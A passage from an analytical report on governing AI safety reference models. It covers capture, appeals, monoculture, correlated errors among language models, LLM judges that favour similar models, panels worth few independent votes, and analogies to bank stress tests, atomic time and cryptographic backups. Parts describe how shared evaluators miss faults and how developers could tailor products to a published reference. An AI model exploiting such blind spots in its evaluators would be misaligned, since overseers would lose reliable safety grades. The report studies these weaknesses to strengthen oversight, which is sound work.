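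Conflict-of-interest rules are easy to adopt, and the ban on pay linked to results is hard to oppose. But disclosing a conflict does not remove it, and separation inside a company does little when its managers want the false figure, as they did at Barclays. A custodian's staff should probably have to wait before joining a company they have graded, though this could make scarce experts even harder to hire.

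A change log stops a custodian from altering a reference quietly, but it works best when the custodian must also answer serious objections in writing. Critics of Dual_EC_DRBG published their warning six years before NIST acted, so a log alone wouldn't have been enough. The Sierra Club had more success with AERMOD because the EPA had to respond to its analysis before changing the model.

Outside audits have found problems that custodians missed or tolerated, including NIST's dependence on the NSA and the private tests at Arena, but both audits came after the damage. Singh and her colleagues had to collect part of their data by repeatedly sampling the site, because Arena had not published which developers were behind the anonymous models. A scheduled audit with full access would be faster and more reliable. It would also need its own funding, for the same reason the custodian does.

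Appeals correct individual mistakes but are a weak protection against capture. Companies have reason to appeal only the grades that are too low, so successful appeals would gradually make the grades more generous. Buyers and researchers should therefore be able to appeal too. The appeal body also has to be independent. In 2008 newspapers and the New York Fed raised doubts about LIBOR, but the banks' trade body remained in charge of it until 2014.

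A planned successor makes delay less profitable, because everyone knows when the old reference will end. Regulators announced in 2017 that they would not compel banks to submit LIBOR figures after 2021, but some dollar rates lasted until 2023 because so many contracts depended on them. A custodian that names the next reference model too early gives developers time to tailor their products to it. It can avoid this by fixing the replacement date and selection rule in advance, but naming the model only when the overlap period begins.

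## Monoculture and the case for more than one reference

A reference model can do harm even if nobody has captured it, because the systems people compare with it may come to share its faults. This is the danger of monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a single-crop harvest. In AI, one trick or blind spot could affect many similar systems at once.

A single reference can make systems alike in two ways. Developers may copy it or build on it, because starting from an officially accepted model with open weights is cheaper than training a new one. They may also train towards whatever the official test rewards, rightly or wrongly, even if their models share nothing with the reference.

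Comparing a model with the reference can then hide a fault they share. Suppose a reference and a chatbot built on it both break the rules in 2 per cent of their answers, until someone finds a trick that raises both rates to 10 per cent. The ratio is still 1, so the chatbot keeps its "Good" grade on AILuminate's scale. The raw violation rate would reveal the problem, but only if the test includes the trick.

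*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) uses the term "component-sharing hypothesis" for the idea that systems with common parts produce common outcomes. In tests on fairness benchmarks, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Results for systems built on the same large pretrained model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. The risk therefore depends both on how many developers start from a reference and on how they change it afterwards.

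### How a better tool can give worse results

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that people can be worse off overall when they all use the same tool, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unexpected happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Neither firm can see how good the candidates are, so each can either rank them itself or use an algorithm's ranking. The firms' own rankings are equally accurate and independent of each other. The algorithm's ranking is more accurate, but it is the same for both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

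The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. This makes a fresh opinion more useful than going further down the same list. The second condition is that the firm choosing later does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves more good candidates behind. If both conditions hold, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use whatever its rival does. But both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

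A small example shows how this happens. Suppose there are three candidates, and only one is any good.

| Position of the good candidate | In a firm's own ranking | In the algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% |
| Second | 20% | 15% |
| Third | 20% | 15% |

If both firms use their own rankings, the one that chooses first hires the good candidate 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the other firm has to choose between the good candidate and the remaining bad one. It gets this right 70 per cent of the time, which is the 60 per cent when it ranks the good candidate first plus half of the 20 per cent when it ranks that person second. The chance that one of them hires the good candidate is therefore:

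0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88%

If both use the algorithm, they hire the first two names on the same list, so the chance is 70 + 15 = 85 per cent. The next table gives each firm's own chance, averaged over choosing first and choosing second.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

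The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up with 42.5 per cent instead of 44. Their combined chance is highest, at 91 per cent, when only one of them uses it.

The loss from sharing an algorithm is usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, with two firms, the loss is about 4 per cent. Under some assumptions about ranking errors there is no loss, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm is better even if everyone uses it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

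The theorem applies only loosely to AI laboratories, because they aren't competing to hire the same person, but they also benefit from an independent second look. If one laboratory's evaluator model misses a dangerous answer, a second laboratory using the same evaluator will miss it too, while a laboratory using a different evaluator might catch it, even if that evaluator is slightly worse.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

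That advantage depends on different models making different mistakes, and there is good evidence that they often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
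| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But agreement also varied between pairs of models. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

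Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This made weaker models look better than they were, because a mistake they shared with the judge counted as correct. It also made stronger models look worse, since even a perfect model would score only 80 per cent if the judge were right on 80 per cent of questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models would have:

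similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64 per cent and would pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3 per cent, so their expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A similarity of zero would mean no more agreement than chance, and one would mean complete agreement. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

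Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. The favouritism also extended to models outside a judge's own family. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

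These results show a correlation and don't establish why models are becoming more alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the choice of baseline also matters. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and every model has a 5 per cent chance of getting each easy question wrong and a 45 per cent chance of getting each hard one wrong. Two models that err independently on each question would both be wrong on 10.25 per cent of the test. Someone who knew only their average error rate of 25 per cent would expect 6.25 per cent and might wrongly conclude that the models were copying each other. A custodian should therefore publish the baseline along with any claim that two references are independent.

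### People whom every system fails

The way monoculture harms people is easiest to see when several systems judge the same person. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined three commercial systems each for images, speech and text, using eleven datasets. All three systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

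Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied the records of 3.4 million people who had applied to 156 employers through pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its algorithms recommended against 42 per cent of applications on average. If those decisions were independent, about 3 per cent of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected for all four, by a rough calculation that ignores differences between jobs. The actual figure was 10 per cent. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten.

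For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the common supplier was responsible, but the comparison probably exaggerates its effect. The economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect many applications.

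Using different language models might not help much. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen independently at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms had used the same model, the figure would have been 75 per cent.

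Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that such figures are little help in working out who ends up without a job. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left out whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. In Kim and colleagues' simulation with a limited number of jobs, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because they could choose among several offers. The firms did best with the latest model from each company. Those models made mistakes that were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but they were also more accurate.

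This reply works for hiring but not for safety grades, because a regulator doesn't have a fixed number of "Good" grades to give out. If every public agency requires "Good" against the same faulty reference, a safe chatbot could lose all its government customers because of one error, and nobody else would necessarily gain. An unsafe chatbot could just as easily pass everywhere.

### What a panel of judges is worth

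The usual remedy for a faulty judge is to add more of them. If three judges each err 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.8%

If three judges are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and always err together, the majority is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the two extra judges are useless. If they instead share a verdict on 40 per cent of answers and judge the rest independently, the majority is wrong 5.7 per cent of the time.

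Statisticians can express this as the number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information:

effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured *r* for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had also labelled. *r* was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges.

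The panel of nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The three pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Variation in the examples' difficulty explained only a small part of the similarity in errors, which partly answers the objection about baselines.

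Other recent work supports this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style and training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that took the median verdict of three or four judges. No jury was clearly better than its best member on any of seven sets of tasks.

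This is a good argument against large panels but not for using a single judge, because a custodian needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and the best one may change from task to task. By Kohli's formula, a second judge with the same correlation raises the effective number of independent judges from 1 to 1.4, while a ninth adds only 0.04. A custodian would gain more from finding judges that make different errors than from adding more judges. Halving the correlation would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

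Kohli's panel did general language tasks, so MLCommons' specially trained jury may do better. MLCommons could check this with the human labels it already has and publish the effective number without naming the models.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Bank regulators have worried about monoculture for years. The US Federal Reserve annually estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the results to decide how much capital they need. In 2019 it declined to publish its models in full, partly because banks might adopt them in place of their own. It warned that such a "model monoculture" could miss risks particular to each bank.

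Banks could also exploit a published model's mistakes. Suppose one type of property loan would lose 9 per cent of its value in a recession, but the Fed's model predicts 6 per cent. A bank with $50 billion of these loans would hold $3 billion against losses of $4.5 billion. If every bank knew this, they might all buy more of these loans and run short of capital in the same recession.

The Fed has since moved towards openness. In October 2025 its board voted 6–1 to seek comment on publishing the models. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that critics feared banks would game the tests. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025) also covers publishing the hypothetical scenarios. Hintze (2026) traces the change to a 2024 lawsuit over the Fed's opaque models and their volatile results. The Federal Reserve (2026)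 decided to run the 2026 test mostly with its 2025 models while it reviewed the comments.

It is too early to tell whether banks will become more alike as a result. Both sides have a reasonable case, since secrecy makes copying harder but also makes mistakes harder to find. The Fed's models are the test itself. The custodian of an AI reference has an easier choice, because it can publish the reference model's weights and still keep the prompts and evaluator models secret.

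### World time

The BIPM calculates the world's official time from about 450 atomic clocks, so it doesn't depend on any single one. It uses a weighted average that gives better clocks more weight. The clocks are spread across more than 80 timing centres, each of which also keeps its own local version of official time.

For this purpose, a good clock is one whose behaviour is easy to predict, because the BIPM can correct for a clock that gains exactly the same amount every day. The BIPM therefore compares each clock's actual rate with its predicted rate over a year and gives more weight to predictable clocks. It also limits each clock's weight to 4 times an equal share, up from 2.5. With 450 clocks, that limit is about 0.9 per cent of the total, so if one clock suddenly jumped by 1,000 nanoseconds, the average would move by at most 9.

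Averaging does little to reduce an error that all the clocks share, so the BIPM also adjusts the result using a much smaller group of highly accurate frequency standards. There are about 26 of these, according to Panfilo's *UTC and UTCr algorithms*. For AI references, the equivalent would be answers that human experts have marked carefully. A custodian would need them even more than the BIPM needs its standards, because AI models are much less independent than clocks. With the correlation Kohli found, 450 AI judges would be worth only 2.5 independent ones.

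### A reserve and an abandoned standard

A second reference can also be kept in reserve. In March 2025 NIST chose an encryption algorithm called HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, its main defence against future quantum computers. The two rely on different mathematics, so a discovery that broke ML-KEM wouldn't necessarily break HQC. In a statement reproduced by MeriTalk, project lead Dustin Moody said "it's essential to have a fallback". Quantum Computing Report (2025) notes that HQC needs more computing power than ML-KEM, which is a reason to hold it back instead of using it everywhere.

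NIST began standardizing HQC as a backup before anyone had broken ML-KEM, and it expected to finish in 2027. An AI custodian that waited for its reference model to fail before preparing a replacement would face a similar delay, with nothing to use in the meantime. It could instead run a reserve model alongside the main reference in every official test, so that it would already know how to convert results from one to the other. Finding a reserve that fails for different reasons is hard. Cryptographers can point to different mathematics as evidence that two algorithms are unlikely to share a weakness, but the fact that two AI models come from different developers is much weaker evidence.

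A standard can stall when every version of it depends on the same software. This happened to Web SQL, a common way for websites to store data on a user's computer, which several browser makers were working on in the late 2000s. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, needed several independent versions before it could approve the standard, but every interested browser maker had used the same database program, SQLite. W3C's *Web SQL Database* (2010) records that work stopped for this reason.

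The Web SQL draft required browsers to support whatever SQLite 3.6.19 supported. Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010) objected that SQLite was a finished product and not a specification. If it contained a bug, nobody could tell from the standard whether other browsers should copy the bug or fix it. Hickson (2011), the draft's editor, responded to such complaints by saying he had repeatedly offered to write a full description, but nobody wanted to build a second version from it. Chrome for Developers later gave security as one reason for removing Web SQL, because SQLite was not originally designed to handle malicious commands from websites.

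A rule that calls an answer safe whenever the reference model would give it has the same defect. The custodian should write rules that define violations independently of any model, so that people can tell when the reference is wrong. W3C's requirement would also be a useful test of those rules. If two teams built evaluator models from the written rules alone and the models often disagreed, the rules would probably be too vague.

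### What plurality costs

Running a second or third reference model is cheap. At the prices assumed earlier, a small model's answers to the official AILuminate test cost $60 per language, so three models would cost $180. The expensive part of checking an evaluator is the human-labelled answers, and additional evaluators can share the same ones. Staff time is the larger expense, because each reference needs its own security, records and bridging studies.

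Using several references also makes results harder to compare. A buyer can't easily rank a chatbot that is "Good" against one reference and another that is "Fair" against a different one. If developers can choose the reference, they will choose the one that makes their model look best. Hedden and Raghavan describe American colleges that all accept either of two entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, so students can take the one that suits them. The same freedom would be a loophole in a safety test. Under the EU's Code of Practice, each provider similarly picks its own safe reference model, although it must justify the choice.

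The custodian can prevent this by testing every system against all the references and combining the results by a published rule. Hedden and Raghavan's simulations support this kind of pooling. They compared firms that shared one noisy estimate of each candidate, firms that each had their own estimate, and firms that shared the average of all the estimates. The shared average did best, followed closely by separate estimates. However, the simulations assumed independent errors, so they overstate how much a custodian would gain from pooling similar AI models.

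### An average, the worst of several, or a rotation

Suppose three reference models break the rules in 2, 3 and 4 per cent of answers, and a chatbot does so in 5 per cent. The table gives the chatbot's ratio and grade on AILuminate's scale under four rules. It also shows how they change if a model that refuses almost everything replaces the best reference, or if a fault raises the worst reference's rate to 10 per cent.

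| Rule | Rates of 2, 3 and 4% | Rates of 0.5, 3 and 4% | Rates of 2, 3 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the average rate | 1.67, Fair | 2, Fair | 1, Good |
| Compare with the worst reference | 1.25, Good | 1.25, Good | 0.5, Very Good |
| Take the chatbot's worst grade | 2.5, Fair | 10, Poor | 2.5, Fair |
| Compare with the middle rate | 1.67, Fair | 1.67, Fair | 1.67, Fair |

"Worst of several" can therefore mean two nearly opposite things. AILuminate's composite uses the worse reference score, which is lenient because a single bad reference can raise everyone's grade. Giving each chatbot its worst grade is strict, and a single overcautious reference can lower everyone's grade. An average reduces both problems without removing either. With three references, the middle value, or median, is the safest choice because one faulty model can't move it outside the range of the other two,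 but it fails if two of them share the fault.

The custodian could instead rotate the references, using a different one each year. A developer that tailored its product to one of them would benefit for only a year. But if the custodian used the 2, 3 and 4 per cent models in turn, the unchanged chatbot would be rated "Fair" for two years and then "Good", as if it had become safer. Each change would also require converting results from one reference to the next, which would add error. Rotation is more useful for test questions, which lose their value once developers have trained on them, than for a reference that people use to compare results over time.

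### A shared reference without a shared product

Defenders of a single reference can reply that a shared reference need not be a shared product. Shops around the world check their scales against the same kilogram but sell different goods. Developers could likewise compare their chatbots with one small open model without selling it, building on it or imitating it.

The reply is convincing for anchor models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the units of Epoch's index, but nobody gets a higher score by resembling them. It is less convincing for a public AI model, because that is meant to be a product and other developers may build on it. It is weaker still for the EU's safe reference models. A company can reduce its duties by showing that a new model is similarly safe, which is easier if the new model shares much of the reference model's design and safeguards. This gives companies a mild reason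 to make their models alike.

The reply fails for evaluator models because every developer that wants a good grade has to satisfy the same evaluator. A custodian that can duplicate only one part of its system should therefore add a second evaluator before a second reference model. It should choose the evaluator whose mistakes on human-labelled answers overlap least with the first evaluator's, even if another candidate is slightly more accurate.
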